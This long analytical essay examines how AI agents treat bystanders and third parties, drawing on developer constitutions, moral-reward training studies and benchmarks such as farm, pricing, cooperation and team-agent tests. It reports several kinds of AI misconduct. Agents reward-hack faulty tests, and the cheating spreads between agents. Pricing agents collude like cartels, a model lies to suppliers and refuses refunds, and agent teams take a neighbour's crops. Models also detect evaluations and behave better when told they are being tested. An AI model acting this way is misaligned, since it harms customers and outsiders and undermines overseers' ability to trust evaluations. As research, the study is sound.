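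When an AI system helps people improve their own deals, those deals can leave out the same outsiders. In an experiment in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026), pairs of people negotiated the sale of a web domain. A language model then interviewed the buyer and seller separately, promised to keep their answers confidential, and proposed a better deal that replaced the original only if both accepted. The pairs accepted 87% of the time and were more satisfied with the result than pairs without the model's help.

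A fictional web domain affects few outsiders. If the same system advised Merck and Ovation on their cancer drugs, it would interview two companies that both gained from the price rise. It could easily interview patients too, but deciding how to use their answers would be harder. Letting patients veto sales could block some that do far more good than harm, while only requiring their losses to be reported would leave the companies free to ignore those losses.

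### Agents that speak for bystanders

If everyone had a capable agent of their own, bargaining might become easy enough for the 600 households to take part. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose a version of this for sharing out resources such as computing power and access to data. Each user gets the same amount of a special currency, and their agent bids with it for them. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who considered a division fair if nobody would prefer someone else's share to their own. Tomašev and colleagues note that harms and risks also have to be distributed, so residents' agents could in principle bid for a quiet street as well as for computing time.

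Equal budgets would remove one disadvantage that bystanders have in ordinary bargaining. A poor household can offer a polluter little, however badly the pollution harms it. With an equal budget, its bid would depend more on how much it cares about the river compared with the other things it could bid for.

Running the agents still costs money. The households save 6 when the plants run Clean and must pay the firms at least 2, which leaves at most 4. If each household's agent costs more than two-thirds of what that household stands to lose, the agents cost more than the households could gain by bargaining. One agent acting for all 600 would be far cheaper and would stop households from leaving the payment to their neighbours. But the households would need a way to instruct it and share the cost, which is much of what a local council already does.

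Results also depend on how capable each agent is. Tomašev and colleagues cite early evidence that more capable assistants negotiate better deals for their users, and warn that equal budgets may not fix this, because a better agent also bids more cleverly. In CoopEval's tests with contracts, the version of Gemini 3 Flash that didn't reason before answering averaged 1.14, while GPT-4o averaged 0.45. Gemini's score was higher than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, so it was gaining at other players' expense.

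On the river, a weak agent would probably lose the farmer money before it let the fish die. Any payment between 2 and 6 gets both plants to run Clean, so a poor negotiator might pay 5.9 where a good one would pay 2.1. The fish are in danger only if the agent fails to reach a deal or signs one with a loophole. A legal right to clean water would protect the farmer from both mistakes, because the plants would have to stay Clean until the farmer agreed otherwise.

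A system that gives each person a budget or a say also gives people a reason to create fake accounts. A firm could invent residents who don't mind the noise, and a fraudster could invent victims who need compensation. Tomašev and colleagues suggest requiring proof that each account belongs to a different real person, for example through an iris scan or confirmation from people the system has already verified. That may be reasonable for people who choose to join an economy, but it is a lot to ask of someone who is involved only because a delivery firm's lorries wake them up.

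Some people will have no agent, or won't want one. Tomašev and colleagues accept that their auctions assume active participation and that these people will need "additional mechanisms", but they leave the details open. Others can't have an agent because nobody knows yet who they are. They include the family that will move to the river next year, the patients who will one day need a drug, and the shopper who would have bought a kettle at 11. A trustee could bargain for such a group, but the group couldn't correct the trustee's mistakes or dismiss it for bad work.

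A tax avoids this problem because it requires an estimate of the loss rather than a list of the people who will bear it. A fee of 3.5 protects the river for next year's family as well as for the farmer. Contracts are more useful when the victims are few, know who they are, and understand their losses better than any official could. Many of an agent's choices are too small or too unusual for anyone to have set a fee or written a contract, so outsiders depend on how the agent behaves when no rule makes it consider them.

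## Teaching language models to consider outsiders

Nobody can write a harm penalty for every situation an agent will meet. A vending agent trained to pay refunds may still come across a customer with an allergy, or a neighbour kept awake by the machine's hum. So developers also try to give language models general dispositions towards people the models don't work for, and rely on the models to apply them in cases nobody planned for. They mostly do this by describing the conduct they want in a long public document and training the model to follow it. Some researchers instead reward a model for moral choices in simple games and hope the training carries over to other situations.

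### What the developers ask for

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the character Anthropic wants its models to have. Claude should be exceptionally helpful "while also being honest, thoughtful, and caring about the world". Its principals include the businesses that build products on it, called operators, and the people who use those products. When its principals' wishes conflict with third parties' wellbeing, Anthropic wants Claude to act like a contractor who builds what the client asks for but won't break the safety codes that protect others.

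When Claude negotiates for someone, Anthropic wants it to be honest and considerate towards the other party without representing that party's interests. A vending agent can push a supplier hard for cheaper soda, but it can't invent a competing quote. The other party may also be an AI agent, and the forum post *Claude's Constitution is an excellent guide for humans too* quotes a request that Claude be courteous to AI agents that aren't its principals.

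Anthropic generally holds Claude to a higher standard for what it does on its own initiative than for what an operator or user requests. It also treats harm that Claude causes directly as worse than harm that someone else freely chooses to do with Claude's help. A pricing agent that learns by itself to keep kettles at 15 would face the stricter standard on both counts. It would have more latitude if the shopkeeper had ordered that price.

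Most of this is left to the model's judgement. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* explains that the company keeps absolute rules for some especially high-stakes behaviour. Rules are more predictable and easier to test, but a model can apply them badly in situations nobody anticipated. Judgement suits decisions about bystanders, who turn up in unexpected places. The drawback is that a pricing agent has nothing comparable to a contractor's written safety code for most of its decisions.

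OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) includes the goal of preventing models "from causing serious harm to users or others". "Others" covers both the supplier and the fish farmer, but the word "serious" may exclude many harms. For example, when two kettle shops raise their price from 11 to 15, customers lose 280 a day in total, but no customer loses more than 4. OpenAI also aims to protect itself from legal and reputational harm, which gives it a further reason to protect outsiders who can sue or complain, but not those who never find out what happened to them.

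Microsoft published a 37-page draft of its Humanist AI Code of Conduct on 14 September 2026 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Much of the draft concerns human control. *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) describes a chain of command with the code at the top, then the operator's policies, then the user's preferences. A model must fail at its task if success would meaningfully violate the code. Messages from other AI systems carry no authority by default, so a model should treat a rival agent's instruction to join a cartel as only a proposal.

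Hennis describes no specific duty to the other side of a deal or to bystanders. The rule about failing at a task could protect outsiders well, but only from conduct that the code prohibits. (Microsoft has a separate document with a confusingly similar name, Microsoft's *AI Code of Conduct*, which binds customers by contract and does not shape the model. It requires them to put strong technical controls on what their applications decide and do.)

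The three companies are also at different stages of using these documents. Anthropic uses its constitution at several stages of training, and has Claude write training examples based on it and rank possible answers by how well they fit it. OpenAI uses the Model Spec as an internal training target, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI Model Spec Evolves Into Comprehensive Framework for AI Behavior* (2026). OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that the public can use the spec to understand and criticise the company's choices. Microsoft was not training on its draft at the time of publication, but planned a revised version towards the end of the year to guide models from 2027.

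Training a model on a constitution doesn't guarantee that it will behave as the constitution describes. Eight months after Anthropic published its constitution, Opus 5.5 still lied to suppliers and refused refunds in Andon Labs' tests.

### Putting duty or welfare into the reward

A company's training combines so many methods that people outside the company can't tell which one produced a given behaviour. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) wrote a moral principle directly into the reward used to train Gemma 2, a small open model from Google.

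The model played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 4 and the other got nothing. In each round, the prompt listed these payoffs and both players' previous moves. The researchers called the choices "action1" and "action2" and never named the game, so that the model couldn't just repeat what it had read about prisoner's dilemmas. Its opponent was either another model that was also learning or the fixed strategy tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move.

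The researchers then *fine-tuned* separate copies of the model, meaning that they trained them further, on different rewards.

| Type of reward | What the model receives each round |
|---|---|
| Selfish | Its own points |
| Duty-based | −3 for defecting against an opponent that cooperated last time, otherwise 0 |
| Welfare-based | Both players' points added together |
| Points and duty | Its own points, minus 3 for defecting against an opponent that cooperated last time |

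Any answer other than the two permitted ones scored −6.

With the selfish reward, defecting always earns the model one more point than cooperating in a single round. With the welfare-based reward, cooperating is always better in a single round, because it raises the players' total from 4 to 6 if the opponent cooperates and from 2 to 4 if the opponent defects. With the combined reward, the better choice in a single round depends on the opponent's last move. If the opponent cooperated, defecting gains 1 point but incurs a 3-point penalty. If the opponent defected, there is no penalty, so defecting is the better choice.

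Against tit-for-tat, the selfish copy learned to defect, although steady cooperation would have earned it 3 points a round instead of 1. The duty-trained copy soon avoided defecting against a cooperator nearly 100% of the time. It also tended to cooperate in general, although its reward didn't require that. The welfare-trained copy learned to cooperate. The copy with the combined reward cooperated and defected about equally often, but avoided defecting against a cooperator. When two models learned together, the welfare-based and combined rewards led to slightly more defection.

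Moral training could also partly undo selfish training. Some copies of the model were rewarded for their own points in the first half of training and given a moral reward in the second. They cooperated less during training than copies given a moral reward throughout, but behaved similarly in later tests. This is encouraging for developers whose models have learned to cheat from business training, although a business offers far more ways to cheat than a two-choice game.

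### Whether the lesson carries over

Tennant and colleagues tested the trained copies on the original game and four others with different payoffs, using new labels for the choices and opponents that moved at random. Against these opponents, cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma earned the model one point less than defecting every round, and its training prompt had always included an instruction to get the highest possible score. The duty-trained copies still almost never defected against a cooperator in any of the five games.

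The welfare-trained copies cooperated almost all the time, even in a game where the players get the highest total by defecting. The researchers suggest that these copies had learned to favour cooperation whatever its effect on the total, because cooperation was always the right answer in training. The copies may instead have been ignoring the opponent's previous move. Under either explanation, a model can behave perfectly in training without learning the principle behind the reward.

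Some of the learned behaviour also depended on particular words. When the researchers swapped the meanings of "action1" and "action2", the model's behaviour changed. When they gave the models unrelated prompts with the same two labels but no payoffs, the models often chose as they had in the prisoner's dilemma, especially if the prompt mentioned a game. Either a general moral value or a habit of picking a certain word could produce that pattern.

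A moral model may also be easier to exploit. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025), which tests models where ethical norms conflict with their incentives, cites earlier studies in which ethical constraints encouraged cooperation but could make a model more vulnerable to selfish agents. The duty-based rule offers some protection because it lets the model defect against an opponent that defected last time.

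### Training games without a bystander

Later researchers have changed how the model learns more than whom it learns to consider. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) keeps the prisoner's dilemma but also rewards the model's reasoning. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scores the reasoning from 0 to 4 on whether it is good, fits duty-based ethics and supports the chosen action, and penalises attempts to game the score. The researchers add half of this score to the game reward. They did not check the judge's scores against people's moral judgements, so the model may just be learning to write what the judge scores highly.

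*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) trains OpenAI's GPT-4o to imitate choices calculated for a prisoner's dilemma where one player moves first. One version learned the choices of a purely self-interested player, and the other learned those of *homo moralis*, an idea from economics. In its simplest form, *homo moralis* is a player that gives some weight to what would happen if everybody did as it does.

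That sounds like a principle that would protect a river, but it doesn't help the fish farmer. Suppose firm A's agent maximises

(1 − *κ*) × its own profit + *κ* × its profit if both firms made the same choice,

where *κ*, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the moral part. Against a Clean rival, Clean is worth 4 and Dirty is worth 6 − *κ*. Against a Dirty rival, Clean is worth 2 + 2*κ* and Dirty is worth 5. Dirty is ahead by at least 1 in both cases, even if *κ* is 1, because the firms earn more when both run Dirty than when both run Clean. The agent has considered what happens if everyone does the same, but its "everyone" is two firms.

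None of these training games includes a bystander. Tennant and colleagues' welfare-based reward, for example, adds up only the two players' points. The table shows what firm A's agent would do if it followed each principle alone.

| Principle | If B keeps running Clean | If B keeps running Dirty |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise the two firms' total profit | No preference | Dirty |
| Do what would be most profitable if both firms did it | Dirty | Dirty |
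| Never run Dirty after the rival ran Clean | Clean | No preference |
| Maximise the total, including the farmer's losses | Clean | Clean |
| Never run Dirty | Clean | Clean |

The rule about the rival protects the farmer only by accident, and only as long as B stays Clean. In the kettle market, the same rule would do harm, because shops that don't undercut a rival unless it has undercut them are behaving like a cartel.

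The last two principles would both protect the farmer, but they require different information. Tennant and colleagues point out that a welfare-based reward requires knowing or reliably estimating what everybody receives, while a developer can often define a duty from what the agent itself observes. For example, the rule "Never run Dirty" requires no estimate of how many fish die. But if the reward also includes profit, the penalty for breaking the rule has to exceed the most that A can gain by running Dirty. A duty also doesn't depend on how much harm is at stake, so an agent would treat its waste at any cost, even if the farmer had moved away.

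Written dilemmas can include any number of outsiders. *MoralReason* (2025) trained models on such dilemmas and tested them on new ones. Utilitarian training, which favours whatever does the most good overall, raised a model's score on that principle from 0.21 to 0.96, and duty-based training raised the corresponding score from 0.21 to 0.66. Training in virtue ethics, which asks what a person of good character would do, remained difficult. The first two are large improvements on unfamiliar cases, but unlike an agent selling kettles, a model answering a written dilemma gives up no profit by choosing the decent option.

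### Instructions without training

A principal usually can't retrain a model, but can easily add a sentence to its prompt, such as "obey competition law" or "do not harm customers". No published experiment seems to measure how much an instruction to spare outsiders reduces their losses in a competitive market. Related experiments suggest that the effect may be small when the instruction conflicts with the agent's goal.

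In *Institutional AI*, a prompt that banned collusion did not reduce it. El and Zou told their models to stay truthful, but training to win readers still nearly tripled the rate of disinformation in one model's social media posts. Rewording the prompt did lower prices considerably in Fish and colleagues' experiment, but the wording that worked appealed to the agents' own interest by reminding them that undercutting would win them sales.

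Even a perfectly obedient agent's behavior would depend on the wording of the instruction. Two agents told to obey competition law could still keep kettles at 15 by watching each other's prices, since the law mostly targets agreements. An instruction not to harm customers would be too strict, because any price above cost takes something from them. The principal would have to specify a baseline, for example by telling the agent to charge no more than it would if it expected its rival to undercut it.

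### Whom an agent should serve

Anthropic and Microsoft both limit how far a model should go for its principal. One objection is that setting such limits is not the developer's job, and that an agent should serve its principal within the law and leave externalities to regulators.

Regulation has a clear advantage on the river. A high enough fee gets both plants to run Clean, whereas restraint by A's agent alone leaves half the pollution in place. A government can also gather evidence about the whole river, and voters can remove it. An unelected developer whose model works for thousands of firms would in effect set pollution policy for all of them, and the model would repeat its mistakes at every firm. If it refused to undercut small stalls like Ann's, for example, customers everywhere would pay more.

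One reason for agents to show restraint is that the law works slowly. The RealPage cases took years to settle, and even the quick response to the flash crash came a month after the losses. Some harm may also be legal, such as high petrol prices that two programs reach without an agreement.

The law has also always relied on people sometimes refusing to do what it allows. A plant manager might refuse to kill the fish in a river, even with a valid permit. If the firm replaces the manager with an agent trained on profit, that protection disappears even though the law has not changed.

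Defenders of loyalty can reply that a manager who refuses answers to an employer, while the firms that use a model may not see its developer's choices. They can also point out that regulation can be fast, since an automatic trading pause works in seconds. Both replies are good, but they don't help where no regulator has acted yet.

The best argument for developers training restraint into their models is that it can apply to competing firms at the same time. If both plants use the same model, both agents run Clean, and neither firm loses business to the other. But either firm could still profit by switching to a less restrained model.

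Lawyers are the usual example of loyal agents, but the American Bar Association's model rules limit what they may do for a client. A lawyer must not help a client commit fraud or knowingly tell the other side something false about a material fact, though bluffing about how much the client is willing to pay is generally acceptable. By that standard, a vending agent could tell a supplier that $1.00 was its limit when it would pay more, but it could not falsely claim that another supplier charged $1.00. The rules also let a lawyer withdraw if the client insists on something the lawyer finds repugnant, and reveal a client's secret to prevent reasonably certain death or serious injury.

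These limits would do little for the fish farmer. If the discharge were legal and killed only fish, the firm's lawyer could resign but would normally have to keep quiet about it. However, a lawyer's loyalty is usually justified on the grounds that the other side in court can have a lawyer too, and a judge hears both. That doesn't apply to the farmer, who has no part in the decision. A supplier haggling with a vending agent is in a position more like the other side's, because it can look after its own interests and refuse the deal. The comparison with lawyers therefore supports hard but honest bargaining with a supplier, but gives much less support for ignoring a bystander.

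Stockbrokers have a duty to outsiders that lawyers mostly lack. A broker must try to get the customer a good price. But under a rule that the SEC adopted in November 2010, a US broker that gives customers access to an exchange must also check their orders, for example to block apparent mistakes. The customer can't switch the checks off. Supporters of restraint can cite this as a case of an agent putting the market ahead of its customer, though supporters of loyalty can answer that a regulator imposed the rule on every broker, so no broker loses business by following it.

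The two sides therefore agree more about honesty than about unpriced harm. Both would usually consider it wrong to lie to a supplier, since fraud is illegal. For bystanders, Endörfer and Larue suggest a narrower duty not to exploit a market failure when the agent can foresee significant harm. This is a sensible minimum. It would cover the dead fish but not Ann's lost customers, and it would leave ordinary business decisions to the principal.

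The agent should also be open about holding back. If A's agent secretly ran Clean and reported that Dirty was unavailable, it would protect the farmer by deceiving its principal. It should instead tell the firm that it won't run Dirty and why, and let the firm decide what to do next. Microsoft's rule that a model should fail at a task rather than break the code also avoids deception and lets the principal decide what to do next, if the model is open about the reason.

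Refusing is harder when the harm is part of the task. If a pricing agent refuses to set a price, the shop can't sell its kettles. The agent's developer therefore has to choose how it will price by default, and tell shopkeepers about that default before they let it set prices.

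## Testing whether an agent spares bystanders

Before a developer tells shopkeepers how its agent sets prices, it needs to check that the agent behaves that way. Researchers have built many *benchmarks*, standard sets of tasks with a score, to measure how AI agents treat one another. Most are little use for this check because their scores include only outcomes for the players, not for bystanders. Two agents running a stable cartel would score well because they are cooperating successfully.

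### Cooperation tests that a cartel would pass

*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 short stories about high-stakes decisions. GPT-5.1 wrote the stories by turning risks from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of ways AI could cause harm, into six classic two-player games. In one story, the defence ministers of two rival states decide whether to limit autonomous weapons. The model reads the story from each minister's side and recommends a choice, so in effect it plays against a copy of itself. It scores a point if the two choices give the ministers the highest combined payoff.

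The models reached that outcome in 61% of the stories but only 47% of the prisoner's dilemmas. The models varied widely in the dilemmas, where Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated with its copy 98% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast did so 2% of the time.

Now suppose the two kettle shops took the same test, and each could charge either 15 or 14.

| Prices | Shop A | Shop B | Both shops | Buyers' surplus | Everyone together |
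|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 15 | 125 | 125 | 250 | 125 | 375 |
| A 14, B 15 | 240 | 0 | 240 | 180 | 420 |
| Both 14 | 120 | 120 | 240 | 180 | 420 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. As in all 490 of Cobben and colleagues' dilemmas, the players' total is highest when both cooperate. Two agents that held the price at 15 would get the maximum score for producing the worst of the three outcomes.

The river example would go wrong too, because the firms' total is highest when both run Dirty. Game theorists call this kind of game Deadlock. Cobben and colleagues chose six of the twelve basic symmetric two-player games and left out Deadlock. That makes sense in a study of failed cooperation, since the players in Deadlock have no cooperation problem to solve, but it leaves the test without games like the river example, where only a bystander has a reason to object.

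Some of the stories include people who aren't players. In one, two psychiatrists run the same drug trial at partner hospitals, and each decides whether to explain the risks fully or pressure patients into signing up. In another, two AI companies decide how fast to automate their clients' jobs. Only the psychiatrists and the companies receive payoffs. The patients are safe in the highest-scoring outcome because pressuring them could cause a scandal that also hurts the psychiatrists. If nobody ever found out, both psychiatrists might gain by pressuring patients, and the same scoring rule would then favour it. Adding a third payoff, for the patients, would fix this.

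Cobben and colleagues also tried to improve the results by adding a few sentences to each story, for example about a binding contract, a payment from the other side or a trusted mediator's advice. Across six models, these additions raised the share of best outcomes by 3 to 31 percentage points, with contracts helping least and mediators most. The mediator text recommends the action that is best for the two players, so some of that gain may come from models following advice. An earlier version of the benchmark, from February 2026, gave gains of 14 to 18 points.

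Contracts and messages backfired in Chicken, a game where each player can back down or press on, and disaster follows if both press on. Each side often pressed on after learning that the other had promised to back down. Disasters rose from 6% of games to 38% with contracts and 26% with messages.

Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare Diplomacy*, tested cooperation in a much longer game. In the board game Diplomacy, seven European powers fight over territories called supply centres, and the first to hold 18 wins. The researchers' version has no winner and lasts a fixed number of years. Each year, a power earns points equal to its supply centres minus its military units. A power with five centres and two units earns 3 points, and it could earn 5 by disbanding both units, at the risk of an invasion.

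The researchers scored each game by multiplying together the seven powers' average yearly points, so one ruined power lowers the score for the whole game. GPT-4 did best of the six models they tested. It and Claude 2.0 beat a player that moved at random, but many of the others didn't. The method matters more than these scores, because all six models are now very old.

The most useful part of the method is a player designed to exploit the others. It plays peacefully until the others have few units left or three years have passed, then switches to a program trained for conquest, and finally disarms to collect points. Just one such player successfully exploited the GPT-4 agents, which kept disarming beside an obviously aggressive neighbour and attributing peaceful motives to it.

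Only the seven powers score points. In Mukobi and colleagues' model of ideal play, the powers divide up the neutral supply centres in the first year and then disband their armies. If anyone lived in those neutral territories, the powers would have to take over their homes to get the best possible score. The researchers acknowledge that their measures use only the players' results, and that later work needs to separate cooperation from collusion.

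Two other well-known tests concern dilemmas among players. Melting Pot (2021) is a collection of small grid worlds for several learning agents, some of which have partly conflicting interests. GovSim (2024) tests whether a society of language-model agents can keep cooperating. CoopEval and CT-Bench, which test contracts and mediators, also leave out bystanders.

### What agents will pay to spare an animal

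A few tests record harm to outsiders. MACHIAVELLI, a 2023 benchmark by Pan and colleagues, scores agents' harmful choices in choose-your-own-adventure games to measure the trade-off between reward and ethical behaviour. But the agent works through a branching story, so it has no rival that can adapt and exploit its restraint.

*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a language model will use extra fuel to spare animals. The model directs two tractors harvesting corn. The steering is automatic, but when an animal is in the way, the tractor stops and the model chooses whether to drive over it, swerve, or leave the pasture. Driving over the animal uses no extra fuel. Swerving usually uses 2 extra units, but about a fifth of the time it uses none. The model's general instructions don't mention animals.

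The field also contains rocks, and an agent that hits one loses 10 units of fuel. Every model avoided at least 99% of the rocks it met, which shows that the models could steer and take fuel penalties into account, so driving errors don't explain the pigs they killed.

The researchers told the model either that its team's score depended on crops and teamwork, or that it also depended on the model's "morality", which they didn't define. The table gives the share of encounters in which the model drove over the animal. The last column shows how many of the farm's own six crops the tractors harvested in an average shift when the instructions mentioned morality.

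| Model | Morality mentioned | Not mentioned | Crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% | 5.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100% | 4.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 91.0% | 4.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.8% | not comparable | 2.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% | 4.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 88.8% | 92.2% | 5.0 |
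| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% | 5.3 |

Without the word "morality" in their instructions, even the models that otherwise spared the most animals drove over almost all of them. The word had much less effect when the models couldn't reason before answering. Even when instructed about morality, Claude Haiku 4.5 drove over 94.3% of the animals with reasoning off, compared with 4.5% with it on. Turning off a pricing agent's reasoning to make it faster or cheaper could also remove much of the agent's restraint.

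Agents gave up very little by sparing the animals. GPT-5.6 Terra killed almost none and still brought in the most corn, and every tractor started with enough fuel to finish the job safely. The researchers then varied the fuel needed to swerve from 1 to 8 units. Claude Sonnet 5 hit 17% of the animals when swerving took 1 unit and 38.7% when it took 8. Terra still spared about 95% at 8 units. But even 8 units is a small sacrifice if the tractor never runs out of fuel, whereas firm A loses more than half its profit when it runs Clean against a Dirty rival.

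The farm also has a human bystander, a neighbour whose corn the tractors can take, and every model took some. Terra took an average of three of the neighbour's five crops per shift, and mentioning morality made no significant difference to any theft. Brazilek and colleagues suggest that this is because the tractor stopped at each animal and presented a choice, while the neighbour's crops were just listed among other destinations. If so, an agent that spares victims pointed out to it may still ignore others. A pricing agent usually gets no message before a price rise telling it that buyers will lose 280.

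An earlier trip-booking benchmark from the same team measures whether an agent notices harm to animals without being prompted. Of the four models that took both tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest on the trip-booking test and lowest on the farm test. Noticing a harm and giving something up to avoid it therefore need separate tests.

### Teams that behave worse than their members

A company may give a job to several agents instead of one. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with organisations of agents running on the same model, using the same 12 tasks for both. Ten required a business plan and were based on real cases in which US regulators had acted against a company. One of these involved a bank that wanted more profit, and the real case ended in a settlement of more than $300 million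 over discriminatory lending.

The other two tasks were to write software. In one, the program had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as sending them home. The researchers measured the average cost and the share of sepsis cases that the program missed, so the evaluation included harm to patients, who took no part in the task.

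On average, the organisations did better than single agents on the business goals and worse on ethics. With Claude Opus 4.1, the single agents' average ethics score was 2.92 points higher on a scale from 1 to 7. Single agents refused more tasks, which raised their score, but the gap was still 2.27 points without the refusals. Another language model gave most of these scores, using criteria adapted from Anthropic's constitution. People who rated 74 of the business plans found the same kind of gap.

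Dividing the work seems to be part of the cause. An agent that handles only the cost analysis may never consider the patients, and the others can ignore an agent that objects. When some agents refused to take part, the others stopped emailing them and finished the plan without them. The restrained firm on the river has a similar problem, because its restraint does not stop its rival. Shen and colleagues do not claim that every model has this gap, and their organisations had no competitors.

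Bad conduct can also spread from one agent to another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. When they worked in teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any of their teammates' work.

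That first difference came from the team instructions, not from teamwork itself. The instructions included a routine statement that code which passed the visible tests was accepted. When agents working alone received the same statement, 30 of 68 cheated. When Vaid removed it from the team instructions, only 4 of 68 did.

After that, the example of other agents mattered more. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated. Even though an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that saw them (34%) still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see six others' work, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

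Warnings from honest agents worked better. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing another agent cheat. That number fell to 12 when one teammate also warned them about the faulty test, and to 2 after a second warning. But warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted a cheat. In a separate comparison, 82% of warned agents cheated if the cheat they saw was marked as accepted, compared with 20% if it had no label.

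The agents in these experiments were teammates, and their cheating harmed no bystander. But competitors can often see what works for a rival. If one vending agent ignores refund requests and nothing happens to it, the others might conclude that this is acceptable. Vaid also found that some agents cheated after seeing only honest teammates fail (14%, compared with none when they had no teammates' work to look at), and honest agents will sometimes fail in a competitive market. A test of restraint should therefore let the agent watch a harmful tactic succeed.

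### What a direct test needs

The table compares the main tests, including two from earlier sections.

| Test | Setting | Whose losses count | Competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melting Pot, GovSim | Social dilemmas | Players | Yes |
| Mukobi and colleagues | Board game | Players | Yes, including an exploiter |
| Cobben and colleagues | High-stakes stories | Players | A copy of the same model |
| Vending-Bench Arena | Vending machines | Each agent's own business | Yes |
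| Lee | Pricing | Sellers and buyers | Yes |
| MACHIAVELLI | Adventure games | People in the story | No |
| Brazilek and colleagues | Farm | Animals and a neighbour | No |
| Shen and colleagues | Consulting and software | Customers, patients and others | No |

Lee's pricing markets come closest to what a developer needs, because they have competing sellers and a measure of what buyers lose. But a seller in those markets could often have raised its own profit by cutting its price, so the experiment doesn't show whether an agent would give up profit to protect buyers.

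The river could provide such a test. Each agent would run a plant for a simulated year, with instructions that told it to maximise profit and did not mention the farmer. The daily report would include the number of dead fish among many other figures on costs, sales, weather and the state of the river. The researcher would record the farmer's losses but keep them out of the agent's score, and would not interrupt the simulation to ask the agent whether it minded killing fish.

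The researcher could then vary the cost of treating the waste, as Brazilek and colleagues varied the penalty for swerving. Suppose the farmer loses 3 on each Dirty day, and the agent keeps running Clean when Dirty would earn it 1.5 more but switches when Dirty would earn it 2.1 more. Its harm weight is between 1.5/3 and 2.1/3, or 0.5 and 0.7. A developer that trained the agent with a weight of 1 would know that the training had only partly worked. Brazilek and colleagues could not do this calculation on the farm, because nobody knows how much fuel a pig's life is worth.

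The result also depends on the rival. Testing an agent against a copy of itself is too easy, because the copy will show the same restraint. When Cobben and colleagues calculated how different models would do together, the share of best outcomes fell from 63% to 57%, and the models that cooperated most with their own copies lost the most. A tougher rival would run Clean until the agent had settled on Clean too, then switch to Dirty and use the extra profit to take the agent's customers. Some agents would probably stay Clean at first and switch to Dirty only as their market share fell, which a short test would miss.

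Low harm can also come from low ability. As Shen and colleagues point out, a system that does nothing is trivially aligned, and an agent that never gets its plant running will not kill any fish. The researcher should therefore run a second version with the same plant and rival but no river. An agent that earns well without the river but less with it is giving up earnings to limit harm, while one that earns little in both versions is bad at running the plant. Opus 4.8's low balance on the vending test was hard to interpret partly because nobody had published a comparison like this.

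Finally, the two agents need a chance to make a deal. If they can exchange messages, they might agree to share a discharge pipe that neither could afford alone. Running the test with and without messages would show whether communication helps or hurts the farmer.

### Whether good conduct carries over

An agent that passes may still behave differently at work, partly because small changes to its instructions can matter a great deal. Brazilek and colleagues' instructions included four bullet points about operating the tractor, none of which mentioned animals. With those points, Claude Sonnet 5 drove over about 18% of the animals and Gemini 2.5 Flash about 39%. Without them, the figures fell to around 3% and 4%. They also tested Gemini with harmless filler of the same length, which had no such effect, so the longer text was not the cause. They suspect that the operating instructions made the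 models act like machine operators following a manual. Most business agents have instructions of that kind.

Numbers can have a similar effect. When Cobben and colleagues added explicit payoffs to their prisoner's dilemma and Chicken stories, the share of outcomes that were best for both players fell by 10.6 percentage points. When they removed the stories and left only the payoffs, the models settled on the selfish equilibrium in 91% of the prisoner's dilemmas, compared with 32% when they had only the stories. A pricing agent works with costs, sales and competitors' prices, which are more like the bare payoffs than the stories, so a test built from vivid stories may make the agent seem kinder than it is.

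Models can also recognise tests. In an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, Claude Opus 4.8 distinguished real deployment data from synthetic copies of the same tasks with 79% accuracy. If half the samples were real, guessing would have given 50%. Making a test look like real work is therefore not enough to fool the model reliably, although a model that can tell the difference when asked won't necessarily check for it unprompted or act differently as a result.

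The farm experiments distinguish between a model working out that it is in a test and working out what the test measures. The table gives the share of animals the models drove over, with morality mentioned in every case.

| Model | Told neither | Told it is a test | Told that animals count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.0% | 10.1% | 0.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.5% | 5.8% | 0.4% |

Knowing they were being tested roughly halved Sonnet 5's rate of harm but didn't significantly change Haiku 4.5's. Knowing what the test measured nearly eliminated harm by both models. Hiding the measure therefore seems more important than disguising the test, which is another reason to mention the dead fish among the other details of a long daily report. Hiding the measure also gets harder once a benchmark is public, because later models may have been trained on text about it. Claude Fable 5.2 recalled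 details from the paper about its vending test.

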